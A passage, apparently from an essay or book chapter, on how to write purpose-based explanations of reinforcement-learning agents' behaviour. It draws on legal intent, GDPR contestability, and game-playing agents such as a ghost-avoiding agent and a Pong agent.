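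A court may ask about intent, because many legal systems treat deliberate harm as worse than carelessness. But the defendant will be a person or a company, not the policy. Even if Ashton and Franklin are right that a model-free agent may have intentions, that doesn't establish what its designers intended. Evidence about the designers would include the rewards they chose, the tests they ran and the failures they knew about. If they set a small penalty for collisions and a large reward for speed, those settings are evidence of the trade-off they built in, though they may not have foreseen its effects. An explanation like "The car swerved to save time" could therefore mislead a court by attributing the motive to the car's policy.

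Luss and colleagues read the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as requiring an explanation for any automated decision that affects people, although lawyers disagree about how far this duty goes. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts about her case, had they been different, would have changed it, so a contrastive explanation will usually help her more than one that cites a purpose.

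### A model sentence

A good explanation by purpose gives readers the evidence along with the purpose. "It turned left to avoid the ghost" does not include any. Suppose that testers have tried the agent on 100 boards that it never met in training, with a dangerous ghost nearby on each. They could then write:

> When a dangerous ghost is within three squares, this agent turns away to avoid being caught. It turned away on 94 of 100 new boards, but on only 12 of them when we made the ghost edible and changed nothing else.

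The numbers are invented, but each part of the sentence prevents a particular misunderstanding. "Within three squares" and "dangerous" keep readers from expecting the same response to a distant ghost or an edible one. "New boards" rules out the possibility that the agent had memorised moves for each board. The figure of 94 shows that the agent sometimes fails, though with only 100 boards the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 88 and 97 per cent.

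The comparison with edible ghosts matters most because it shows that on at least 82 of the 94 boards where the agent turned away, it did so because the ghost was dangerous. Without the comparison, the testers could not have ruled out that the agent usually turns that way on such boards, or that it flees from every ghost. If the agent had also turned away from most of the edible ghosts, as the one in the student project did, the testers should have written "to keep away from ghosts" instead of "to avoid being caught".

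Some readers will still take "in order to" to mean that the agent foresees being caught. If nobody has run a devaluation test, the writer should add a second sentence: "We have not tested whether it can predict what happens if it stays." A player may need only the sentence "It nearly always runs from a dangerous ghost that is close." The developer should get the six boards on which the agent failed, with the reward components if there are any. An investigator would also want to know which policy version the testers used, who chose the boards, and how the agent behaved when they replayed the event.

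Trying to complete the sentence can also show that the purpose is wrong. The losing Pong agents had an impressive success rate at returning the ball, but they lost heavily once the opponent's paddle stood still. A writer who began with "When the ball approaches, this agent moves its paddle in order to return it" would have to replace that with something like "This agent moves its paddle to match its opponent's, which usually returns the ball."
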